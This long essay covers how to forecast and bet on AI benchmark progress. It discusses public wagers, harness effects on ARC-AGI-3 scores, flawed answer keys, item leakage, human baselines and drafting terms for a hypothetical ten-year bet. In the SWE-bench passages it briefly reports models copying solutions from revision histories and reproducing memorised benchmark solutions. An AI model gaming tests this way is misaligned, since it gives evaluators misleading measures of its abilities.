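Besiroglu also changed sides, betting in March 2025 that within five years AI would produce number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. His opponent was Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who had been making fun of exaggerated claims about AI. Besiroglu risked $250 to win $750, so he would profit on average if the chance of success was above 25%. The AI had to work on its own, and Litt would judge the quality. Besiroglu's version of the terms, which Jessica Taylor quotes in *2025 in AI predictions*, also limited the computing cost to $100,000 per paper.

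Litt conceded the bet in early August 2026, less than a year and a half later. *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Be Giant's interview with him, explains that OpenAI had just announced new results on ten open problems in mathematics. The *Annals* had not accepted any AI-written paper, and Litt said that what he had bet against still hadn't happened, but he expected it very soon.

He said he was wrong because progress was faster than he expected and the systems needed fewer human skills than he had thought. In 2025 the systems already had far more mathematical knowledge than any person but did little good research with it, so he concluded that they lacked something essential. Some of the missing abilities turned out to be easy to add, and others were unnecessary because the systems' strengths made up for them.

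He had also assumed that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. He says the systems do high-quality work on only a small part of what mathematicians do, but that may be enough to lose a bet about papers of a certain quality.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

The bet between Marcus and Brundage demands far more of AI than the others do. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage list ten tasks. A system has to:

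1. follow the plot of a new film and know when to laugh;
2. answer questions about a new novel that go beyond its literal text;
3. write engaging obituaries without made-up facts;
4. learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert;
7. write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize;
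8. write screenplays worthy of an Oscar;
9. make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize;
10. translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus and Brundage have bet on whether AI will be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, with little or no human help on tasks 7 to 9. If it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

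The bet therefore favors Brundage only if the probability that AI succeeds is above 20,000 / 22,000 = 91%. Marcus needs only a 9% chance that AI falls short, and both men warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

The list makes 91% a very bold claim. Even if AI manages the other seven tasks, Brundage needs one of the three prize-level ones. If those seven were certain and the three were independent and equally likely, each of the three would need a 55% chance to give him a 91% chance of winning. That 55% would have to be higher if any of the seven were in doubt.

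A footnote complicates the 91%. Both men promised to give away their full amounts whoever wins, so the result decides only who chooses the charities. Suppose that Brundage would have given $20,000 to his own favourite charity anyway, and that he values a dollar to Marcus's choice at *v* times a dollar to his own. If he wins, he directs $22,000, and if he loses, Marcus does. He breaks even when

22,000*p* + 22,000*v*(1 − *p*) = 20,000.

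If Brundage sees no value in Marcus's charity, *p* is 91% as before. If he thinks it does half as much good as his own, *p* falls to 82%. The bet shows that Brundage was confident, but the probability he had in mind could have been below 91%.

Mutually agreed judges will decide the outcome, with wide discretion. They will consider whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost, which the two men put at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task can count even if nobody has built a product for it. The tasks shouldn't need ten completely separate systems, though some tailoring is allowed.

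They also amended the terms after the mathematician Litt raised concerns about the proof task. The task is now restricted to 20 papers that rely mainly on results already in computer-readable libraries, and the system must get all 20 right. Even a system that succeeds on 95% of such papers would do that only 36% of the time.

Forecasters initially favored Marcus. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him an 83% chance of winning and Brundage 17%. At those odds, Brundage's side of the bet had an expected loss of more than $16,000. But the site's users also gave AI a 90% chance of completing the proof task and a 99% chance of completing the novel task by 2030, so they doubted the deadline and the hardest tasks more than the rest of the list.

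The bet remains open in late 2026. Marcus predicted in 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year, and Taylor judged him correct. She thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task, but not any four tasks. She made that judgment before the mathematical results that changed Litt's mind, so the number of tasks AI can pass may well be higher now. Passing eight would still require at least one book, screenplay or discovery of prize-winning quality.

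### Why famous bets are a biased sample

The AI side won all four finished bets. This is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the AI side can win early, while its opponent usually has to wait for the deadline. Suppose people make 100 bets with eight-year deadlines, and AI succeeds in half of them, at times spread evenly over the eight years. After four years, the AI side will have won all of the about 25 finished bets, even though each side will eventually win 50.

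The bets aren't independent either. Barnett or Besiroglu took part in four of the six, and the first two of those were about the same seven milestones. GPT-4 led Barnett to concede his bet and, within the same month, badly hurt Caplan's chances of winning his.

Readers also hear mostly about certain bettors and results. An Econlib post from early 2020 discusses Caplan's record, which then stood at 20 wins and no losses. The odds against calling 20 coin tosses in a row correctly are more than a million to one. The post points out that such a record would be unimpressive for an unknown investor, because a few dozen among tens of millions would get one by luck. It treats Caplan's record as extraordinary because his bets were mostly at close to even odds and few public figures have such a list of bets.

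That record probably shows skill at choosing bets. Even with a 90% chance of winning each one, Caplan would have had only a 12% chance of winning all 20. But his latest win was a bet that no country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left a month after the deadline. Skill at betting that things will stay much the same was little use on a test where scores rose from a D to an A in a few months.

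Taylor checked twelve predictions about AI in 2025 that people had made over the previous three years. In this sample, by contrast, nine overestimated AI and only one underestimated it. One person had expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of the year, but the best score was about 37%. The programmer Victor Taelin had offered to bet up to 100k that his company would have AGI by then, and Taylor marked that prediction as false. If somebody had accepted the offer, the famous AI bets might include a large win for sceptics.

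Taylor warns that her sample is biased too, because people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot from AI. Many of the predictions had deadlines within about a year, and several concerned AGI, jobs or serious accidents, whereas the finished bets mostly concerned tests or papers and had deadlines three to eight years away. Suite S is closer to the bets in both subject and timescale, but its deadline is ten years away, and the only one of these bets to run its full term lasted three years.

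## What does an unclear test or threshold do to the forecast?

In September 2022 Scott Alexander and Surge AI's raters judged the same pictures, and he counted three successes while they counted one. A difference like that can decide a bet even when both sides agree about how good the systems are. Something similar could happen with the invented suite S if two evaluators test the same model in December 2036 and one records 340 correct answers while the other records 370. Anna and Ben would then have agreed on a threshold but not on how to measure whether the model met it.

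### The software around the model

On the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, so either side of a bet on whether it would reach 90% could have claimed to have won.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games that take many moves, and the two harnesses differ in what they carry over from one move to the next. ARC Prize's standard harness carries over only the notes the model saves. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the history when it gets long. The table shows some of the results by "reasoning effort", a setting for how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

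| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score far more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the standard harness.

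OpenAI had criticised the standard conditions five weeks earlier. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra also suggest that the standard conditions lower scores.

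ARC Prize now publishes both the standard harness score and the adapter score. It prefers the standard harness for comparing companies because every model works under the same conditions. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness. For a prediction that *some* AI system will pass, the adapter score seems more natural, since the memory features are part of what OpenAI sells.

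Mixing harnesses also distorts a trend. TNW admits that its launch coverage, like much of the press coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. In log-odds, that comparison makes the improvement look three times as large as it was on the standard harness.

The score can also depend on how many attempts count. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, but it solved only four problems in both. Its score was 13% if one run counted and 17% if a success in either run was enough.

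### What a run may cost

The best entry in the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24% and spent about $0.20 on computing per task. Outside the competition, Chollet and colleagues verified a score of 54% at $31 per task for a software harness that the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro. Without the harness, the model had scored 31% at $0.81 per task. At these prices, the 400 items of suite S would cost about $80, $12,400 and $324, respectively.

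The gap between 24% and 54% is 1.3 in log-odds, about as much as scores on S rose in 2026. Money doesn't explain all of it, because the competition used a separate, fully private set of tasks and its entrants worked under other restrictions. Still, the gap suggests a rough estimate that a cost limit on S would probably delay a pass by a year or so at the current rate of progress. Computing also tends to get cheaper, so a limit that rules out the best system in 2028 may not rule out an equally good one in 2036.

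A cost limit can also exclude a lower score while keeping a higher one. Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of about $26,000 and 99.9% at a cost of about $19,000. A $20,000 limit would have kept the higher score and excluded every run on the standard harness.

"No more than a human would cost" is hardly clearer. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game they attempted, before bonuses. It also calculated that the electricity to power a brain for that long would cost 0.067 cents. The first figure is about 19,000 times the second.

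### Wrong answers in the key

Professional mathematicians wrote and checked FrontierMath, but many of its problems still contained errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review with AI help had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure was 42%, or 147 of 350 problems. The June update corrected 135 of these and removed the other 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

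Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores then rose for all models but their ranking hardly changed. Wrong answer keys lower every good model's score by roughly the same number of points, so they distort comparisons between models only a little, but they distort predictions about a fixed threshold much more.

Suppose that 4% of the answers in suite S's key are wrong, and that a system gets no credit for answering those 16 items correctly. It then has to get 360 of the other 384 right, or about 94%. If 12% of the key is wrong, only 352 items have correct answers in the key, so even a perfect system falls short of 360. The table also shows the effect on the date, using the same logistic curve as before but fitted only to the items with correct answers in the key.

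| Wrong keys in S | Needed on sound items | Years to 360 at the 2026 speed | Years at half that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 4% (16 items) | 94% | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 8% (32 items) | 98% | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 9% (36 items) | 99% | 3.8 | 7.5 |
| 10% (40 items) | 100% | never, on this curve | never, on this curve |
| 12% (48 items) | impossible | never | never |

If up to about 8% of the answer keys are wrong, the errors only delay S, which has time to spare. If more than 10% are wrong, the prediction fails however good AI becomes. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate the chance that more than 40 keys are wrong and stay wrong; a guess at the average error rate is of little use. If that chance is 10%, a forecast of 78% drops to 70%.

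#### The software tests

SWE-bench Verified came close to this situation, even though software engineers had already screened its 500 programming tasks for mistakes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 82 (59.4%) of the 138 tasks that the o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each of the 138. In one flawed task, a correct fix failed unless it contained a function whose name the task description never mentioned.

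If no system could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, and the median forecast in that year's survey had been 88%. Respondents who seemed to have overestimated AI may have been forecasting a score that a system could hardly reach without cheating.

But models can sometimes pass a flawed task. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. OpenAI counted 200 in a review with AI agents, and human engineers counted 249. The best models had already reached 80.3%, which would have been impossible if none of those tasks could be passed.

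Some of the flaws raise models' scores, because an incomplete fix can pass when a task's tests check too little. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects' revision histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%, which would cap scores at between 76% and 85%. That range fits the scores better than the 70% ceiling one might infer from OpenAI's estimate.

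#### When the keepers repair the test

Correcting the answer key helps, but it can create a new ambiguity. Epoch AI removed seven of the 50 problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, or 14%. If the keepers of suite S removed the same share of its 400 items, 344 would remain. Thresholds of 90% and 360 items are the same before the removal, but afterward the first would require 310 correct answers and the second would be impossible to meet.

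Tests without a simple answer key have a similar problem. In a recent test of AI-written proofs, expert graders accepted an answer if its flaws were minor and easy to repair. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* says some answers fell right on that line, so the final scores depended slightly on chance. If a computer checks the proofs, no grader is needed, but the question must still be stated correctly. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* reports that AI translated 18 of 68 open problems into a language that a computer can check, and warns that the translations may contain errors.

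### Leaked items

SWE-bench Verified was also contaminated. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorized material, with up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their official solutions word for word. Google's model did this for one task when given only the task's ID.

OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only" that was never clearly specified in the description, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. If all 31 were among the 82 flawed tasks, the ceiling would rise from 418 to 449, one task short of 90%.

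A score above the number of sound items is therefore a warning sign. On suite S, where the key is wrong on 48 items, a system could score 360 only by giving at least eight wrong answers that matched the key. The prediction would come true, but the score would be good evidence that the key had leaked.

A small leak makes a high threshold only slightly easier to reach. If 40 of S's 400 items leak and a system gets all of them right, it still needs 320 of the other 360, or 88.9% instead of 90%. Even if half of the suite leaked, a system would need 80% on the rest. By contrast, 40 wrong answer keys would raise the requirement on the other 360 items to 100%. Leaks matter most when nearly all the items leak, or when the best systems are just below the threshold at the deadline.

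Keeping S private reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. To test a commercial model, the keepers usually have to send the items to the developer's computers. Chollet and colleagues call 120 of ARC-AGI-2's tasks "semi-private" for this reason and keep another 120 fully private for the competition. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI used for testing, and to their solutions. Epoch AI held back the other 20, so anyone with the full results can check whether OpenAI's models do better on the 28 than on the 20.

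Chollet and colleagues also describe a subtler form of contamination. They argue that today's systems reason well only in areas that their training covered, so a model can be over-prepared for a *kind* of puzzle even if it has never seen the hidden ones. It is hard to say whether this should count against a score, since students prepare in the same way when they practise on old exams.

### Luck near the threshold

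If suite S's items are independent, a system with a long-run rate of only 88% will still meet the threshold by luck in about one run out of eight, and it has about a 48% chance of doing so at least once in five runs. A system with a long-run rate of 91% will miss the threshold by bad luck in 22% of its runs.

A lucky run affects the date when a system reaches the threshold more than the probability that one reaches it by the deadline. At the 2026 rate of progress, the best score rises from 88% to 90% in less than two months. A lucky run could decide whether the prediction comes true only if progress had slowed so much that the best systems were still around 88% as the deadline approached.

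A score also depends on luck in which questions are on the test, and repeated runs don't reduce that luck. The International Mathematical Olympiad has six problems a year. In 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved the same five, just enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the difficulty of that year's problems made the result uninformative.

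Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates olympiad problems for difficulty. The olympiad usually has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. In 2025 he rated five problems between 5 and 25 and the sixth at 50, a rating he had given only two other problems since 2000. AI systems had already solved problems harder than those five, but none nearly as hard as the sixth. One of Google's models had solved a 30 that May, and its AlphaProof system had solved a 40 the year before.

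The same models might well have missed the gold medal if the fifth manageable problem had been a second hard one. That medal counted towards Barnett and Besiroglu's bet and settled a question in the 2022 forecasting tournament. Luck in the choice of problems didn't matter for long, though, since several AI systems got a perfect score in 2026.

Luck in the choice of items enters suite S only once, when its authors write the 400 items. Averaging five runs reduces the random variation between runs but does not correct for a lucky or unlucky choice of items.

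### Which humans count?

Some forecasts set the threshold at human performance instead of a number, so the choice of humans matters as much as the test. On ARC-AGI-3, "human level" could mean 48% or 100%. ARC Prize states that people can solve every game in the test, while OpenAI estimates from play records that the average tester would have scored 48%. Both can be true, because the scoring compares a player's number of moves with the median among people who finished the level, and many people needed more moves or never finished.

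In 2026 people disputed a similar question about forecasting itself. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which gives AI systems 500 questions about the future every two weeks. Half are "market questions" from prediction sites, and half are "dataset questions" that a program generates from statistics such as inflation rates. Its comparison of AI systems with superforecasters relies on answers the superforecasters gave in July 2024.

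Newer AI systems have never answered those questions, so the institute has to estimate who would have done better. It adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the questions and links old and new questions through models that answered some of both, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* In October 2025 the best model had an adjusted score of 0.101, slightly worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. Extending the trend gave November 2026 as the date when the best model would match the superforecasters, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

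In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* described several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, it would do at least this badly against them 41% of the time. Earlier that month, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* had calculated that the top professionals were still slightly ahead and would remain so for about six months.

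"Statistically indistinguishable" is an odd threshold because it gets easier to meet as the evidence gets worse. Suppose a system's Brier score is 0.02 worse than the superforecasters', with a standard error of 0.02. The one-sided p-value is 0.16, so the two count as indistinguishable. Four times as many questions would halve the standard error, so the same gap would give a p-value of about 0.02 and the system would fail.

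Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the answer, objected strongly in *Not So Fast*. The company complained that the superforecasters of 2024 worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and keep revising. It also doubted that the market questions test much judgement, since one was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

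Another weakness of the market questions is that systems on the main leaderboard see the current market price. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 mostly copied it, with a correlation of 0.994 between its answers and the prices. Dominus (2026) reports in *The copier line* that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had beaten the price after allowing for the number of tests. An entry from Cassi AI and the superforecasters' median came closest. A system may therefore need to do little more than stay close to a good price to rank above the superforecasters on these questions.

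The institute admits that its comparison gets less reliable over time and plans a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, concludes that leaked information or statistical noise could still explain the claimed equality. On present evidence, AI systems have roughly matched the superforecasters' 2024 scores, but nobody has shown that they match a team of superforecasters working on the same questions at the same time.

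Superforecasters had expected something like this. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, their median date for AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline was 2028, against 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many of those who gave early dates also thought the win wouldn't mean much. One noted that with enough systems entering every two weeks, some system would eventually beat the baseline by chance. Their early dates were forecasts of the score, as the question required.

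### From several readings to one probability

When a forecaster can't find out how the judge will measure the result, they can again use the law of total probability. They estimate the chance of a pass under each possible reading of the question, multiply it by the chance that the judge will use that reading, and add the results.

For suite S, a strict reading might allow only a plain harness, a modest budget and the average of five runs. A loose one might accept any harness, any budget and the best single run. If the chance of a pass is 60% on the strict reading and 95% on the loose one, and both readings are equally likely, the answer is

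0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 77.5%.

With a 80% chance of the strict reading it would be 67%.

Every result that passes under the strict reading also passes under the loose one. There is therefore a 60% chance of a pass under both readings, a 5% chance of a failure under both, and a 35% chance of a disputed result that passes only under the loose reading. The 77.5% is the 60% plus half of the 35%.

The rule for disputed results matters a lot. If Anna and Ben cancel the bet whenever the two readings give different results, only the undisputed cases remain, and the chance of a pass among those is 60 / 65, or 92%. A bet at 3 to 1 on slightly favours Anna at 77.5% and strongly favours her at 92%, although nobody's opinion about AI has changed.

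Unclear terms can make two people's forecasts differ even when they agree about how AI systems will perform. Suppose Anna and Ben both put the chance of a pass at 60% under the strict reading and 95% under the loose one. If Ben assumes the strict reading will apply, he will say 60%. If Anna thinks there is an 86% chance that the loose reading will apply, she will say 90%. Those are the probabilities they have given all along, and a bet between them would then be about who decides which reading applies, and how.

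A judge who chooses the reading after seeing the result may be influenced by it, for example by choosing the loose reading when the system is obviously impressive. If so, the forecaster needs to estimate the chance of each reading given each kind of result, instead of using a fixed weight such as 50%.

### Predicting the judge

Some questions, such as whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists or the survey question about what most of an expert panel will agree on, depend on the opinions of particular people. A forecaster has to predict those opinions as well as the technology.

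The full question in Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) adds "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction", so the outcome depended on the judgment of Chen, who runs Surge AI. The combined forecast of 85 people stood at 90%, but the question resolved as no. In Surge AI's test of January 2024, the best model was still one scene short of winning.

Suppose a forecaster was 90% sure that some model would draw three scenes well enough to satisfy Alexander. If there was a 70% chance that Chen would then agree, and he would never accept pictures that Alexander rejected, the chance of a yes was 63%. The dispute over Alexander's pictures, three months before the question opened, was evidence that Chen's standard was higher.

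The result doesn't show whether forecasters were wrong about the models or about how Chen would judge them, and the two mistakes call for different corrections. A forecaster who overestimated image models should lower other forecasts about them, but one who misread Chen only needs to revise their expectations of Chen's judgments.

### What doubtful questions do to a forecaster's record

Forecasting sites often cancel a question when nobody can agree on the answer, and cancelled questions don't count in anyone's record. This can skew the records, because disputes tend to arise when a system almost passes, or passes in a way that some people reject, so the cancelled questions are not a random sample.

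Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to each of 100 predictions and 80 come true, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. If 10 of the 20 failures are voided as near misses, the record becomes 80 successes out of 90, or 89%, and the forecaster looks too cautious. If instead 20 of the successes are voided because somebody objected to the harness or the budget, the record becomes 60 out of 80, or 75%, and the forecaster looks overconfident.

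Unresolved questions can distort a forecasting record in a similar way. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that only a fraction of ForecastBench questions have resolved, mostly short-horizon questions and questions drawn from datasets. A good score on these is weak evidence of skill on questions that take years to resolve and depend more on judgement.

Ajeya Cotra's review of her own forecasts shows how much can depend on a few doubtful cases. In January 2026 she named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she put at about 20%. In August she reviewed them in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models.

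| Her forecast | Done | Doubtful | Not yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tasks at 80% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Five tasks at 20% | 0 | 1 | 4 |

One of the doubtful tasks was to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. One AI model rated this as probably done but undocumented, and the other rated it as probably not done. Cotra leaned towards the second view but called the result unclear, partly because a system might manage it if someone spent more on software and computing than a party is worth. Another doubtful task was to make a simple story game from a one-paragraph request. Such games exist, but she suspected that people had given the AI more help than a single paragraph.

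The third was to write a paper good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions by then, and she was ready to count the task as done until several people told her that the systems couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. She had mostly been thinking of the mathematics, so she decided that AI had met the prediction in spirit, though not clearly by its wording.

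If the year had ended in August, the treatment of these three tasks would have decided how good a forecaster she looked:

| Treatment of the three doubtful tasks | Successes at 80% | Successes at 20% | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as done | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.16 |
| Count them as not done | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.22 |
| Leave them out | 2 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 0.13 |

Counting the unclear tasks as done gives perfect calibration. Leaving them out gives the best Brier score, which is a good reason to be suspicious when forecasters drop their own unclear questions. Cotra reported all ten tasks, so readers can redo the scoring. She also notes that she chose these tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI. A forecaster who accepts only perfectly clear questions will therefore build a record on the kind of task AI does best.

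#### When to give a range

Anna needs one number for a bet because she has to accept or refuse the odds. At a price of 75 cents, she can decide using the 77.5%, but not using a range of 60% to 95%. She also needs one number for a forecast that will be scored with the Brier rule.

A range is more useful when readers will choose which interpretation of the test matters to them. A company that wants to know whether it can afford such a system in 2036 needs the 60% forecast for the strict interpretation, and someone who worries about what a well-funded laboratory could do needs the 95% forecast for the loose one. An average of the two would suit neither. It is best to state the interpretation with each probability, as in "60% with a plain harness and a modest budget, 95% with no limits". Forecasters can then calculate a Brier score for each probability at the deadline, whereas a bare "60% to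 95%" would be compatible with almost any result.

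## How should the terms of a ten-year benchmark bet be written?

Anna and Ben's argument began with the sentence "AI will pass most of suite S within ten years". Metaculus's *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend checking whether a clairvoyant could say definitely that the event did or didn't happen, a check they credit to Philip Tetlock. A clairvoyant who knew every test score of the next decade would still have to ask Anna and Ben how many items count as "most", who has to run the test, and how much the system can spend.

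The terms below answer those questions. Suite S, its keepers and the judges are all invented.

### What counts as a pass

1. The test is version 1.0 of suite S, the 400 items that its keepers hold on 1 December 2026.
2. A system passes if it gets at least 1,800 answers right out of 2,000 in five official runs in a row. Nobody rounds the total.
3. The keepers may correct the answer key and remove items that are faulty or have leaked. A system then needs 90% of the remaining answers, rounded up to a whole answer.
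4. Any AI system is eligible, released or not, as long as the same software and settings handle every item and no person helps.
5. The system may use any tools that work without the internet. It submits one answer to each item and doesn't see the marks.
6. A run may cost at most $14,000 in December 2026 dollars, and the developer must document the cost.
7. Only runs that the keepers carry out or supervise count. Each developer may enter one system per quarter.
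8. The developer must have finished the system and its harness by 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2036, and the keepers must publish the result by 31 March 2037.
9. The first pass ends the bet, and Anna wins. Neither side knows of a pass before today.

The bet needs to give the date of the test version it uses, because test-makers keep changing their tests. Binksmith and colleagues expected Cybench to change, so they tied their 2025 survey question to the 40 tasks in the original August 2024 paper. Anna and Ben can't see private items, but the people who keep those items can give them a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Corrections then go in a separate, dated list.

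The people who maintain the answer key should check all of it for errors. If they check only the items the leading system missed, corrections can raise its score but not lower it.

The rule about attempts follows the principle in AI Digest's surveys that a system shouldn't have an advantage that people taking the same test lack. On RE-Bench, a system could make many attempts and keep the best because the human experts could also see their scores as they worked, according to Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved*. The rules copied in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* forbid this for METR's software tasks, since engineers at work have nothing that marks their solutions automatically. Binksmith and colleagues refused to count o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified for the same reason, as it was the best of five attempts. A person taking suite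 S wouldn't see the answer key, so a system may write a hundred drafts and compare them, but it must choose one itself.

Without a limit on entries, a developer could also keep entering systems until one passed by luck. If it entered ten nearly identical versions of a system, each with an 8% chance of passing, and their results were independent, there would be a 57% chance that at least one passed.

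#### Setting the cost limit

AI Digest's organisers cap a system's computing costs at what a person would be paid to do the same work. People and systems fail on different items, so the organisers calculate this limit by ranking the items by what it would cost to have people solve them. If a system solves 90%, they add up the costs of the cheapest 90%, then add the highest of those costs once for each item the system missed.

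Suppose that 200 of suite S's items would cost $20 each, another 160 would cost $50, and the last 40 would cost $500. For a system that gets 360 right, the limit is

200 × $20 + 160 × $50 + 40 × $50 = $14,000.

Anna and Ben should do this calculation once and write down the result, because by 2036 AI may have changed the wages for such work, and somebody would have to hire people to find out. Metaculus generally prefers to adjust prices for inflation in questions that run ten years or more. At 3% inflation, an unadjusted $14,000 would buy only as much in 2036 as about $10,400 buys now.

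The developer has to document the cost of the run because an unreleased system may have no price. Binksmith and colleagues had to list o3's 24% on FrontierMath as unconfirmed because they could only estimate its cost.

#### Evidence and dates

Anna and Ben should name the exact page on which the keepers publish results. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025) even names the column of the leaderboard. The published record may still be incomplete. Epoch AI notes that the final RE-Bench result for 2025 covered only five of the seven tasks, and that two models which might have beaten it had no score. Epoch AI also changed its OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review. The three months after the deadline leave some time for late results and corrections.

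The terms should name a time zone, since it could decide the bet if a result arrives on New Year's Eve. When the AI Futures Project announced that its 2026 survey would close at the end of the day "anywhere on Earth", UTC+12, UTC−12 and UTC+14 all came up in the comments, a range of 26 hours. Metaculus uses UTC unless a question specifies another time zone.

Whether the deadline applies to the system or to the test matters more. Manifold's *How autonomous will AI be* counted models released by February 2026 and used their scores as of 30 April. The earlier deadline should also apply to the harness, or a model from 2036 could pass with software written in 2037.

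A past case also supports including the statement that neither side knows of an earlier pass. Metaculus once asked whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026. Facebook turned out to have one already, so Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous.

### Terms for ten years of change

10. If the keepers withdraw S, or fewer than 300 usable items remain, the judge chooses a successor test and sets an equivalent threshold.
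11. If no system passes, Ben wins, provided that the keepers tested leading systems from at least three developers during 2036.
12. If they didn't, or if the judge found no comparable successor, the judge declares the bet void after the deadline, and both sides get back their stakes with the income. A slowdown in AI development doesn't void the bet.
13. The judge is Chloe. If she can't serve, Dev takes over, and after him Esther. If none of them can, Anna and Ben each name one person, and those two choose a judge.
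14. The judge settles only what these terms leave open, decides disputed facts by what is more likely than not, and has no bet on S.
15. Either side may concede in writing at any time by paying in full. A concession is final.
16. Both sides must sign any change. Every January they check that they can still reach each other and the judge, and list any term that has become unclear.
17. Anna stakes $450 and Ben $150, and an invested account holds the money.

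The successor clause needs an equivalent threshold because scoring 90% on another test could be much harder. AI Digest's 2026 survey accepts a new METR suite if it is clearly a successor and its questions are comparably difficult. Those conditions may not be enough, since a trader on Manifold noticed that METR's revised suite raised the figures for late 2025, which would make growth during 2026 look slower.

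The judge can set the new threshold from systems that have taken both tests. Suppose one system scored 50% on S and 35% on the successor, and another scored 75% and 60%. In log-odds, their scores are 0 and 1.099 on S, against −0.619 and 0.405 on the successor. Each unit on S therefore corresponds to 0.933 on the successor, and the 90% threshold (2.197) becomes

−0.619 + 0.933 × 2.197 = 1.43,

which is a score of about 81%. Keeping the threshold at 90% would demand about seven more months of progress at the 2026 speed, or fifteen at half that speed. Two systems are the bare minimum for this, and the keepers have to run them on the successor while S still exists for comparison.

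#### If nobody runs the test

Suppose a forecaster gives a 78% chance that a system passes if testing continues, and a 10% chance that testing stops before any system has passed. If Ben wins when testing stops, Anna's chance of winning is 0.9 × 0.78, or about 70%. If the bet is void in that case, her chance is 78% among the cases that count. She needs 75% to break even, so the forecaster should take her side only if the bet is void when testing stops.

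Voiding the bet whenever there is no official pass would go too far, because then Ben could never win. Metaculus warns against questions that can realistically resolve only as yes or annulled. The agreement therefore gives Ben the win if the keepers were still testing leading systems in the last year.

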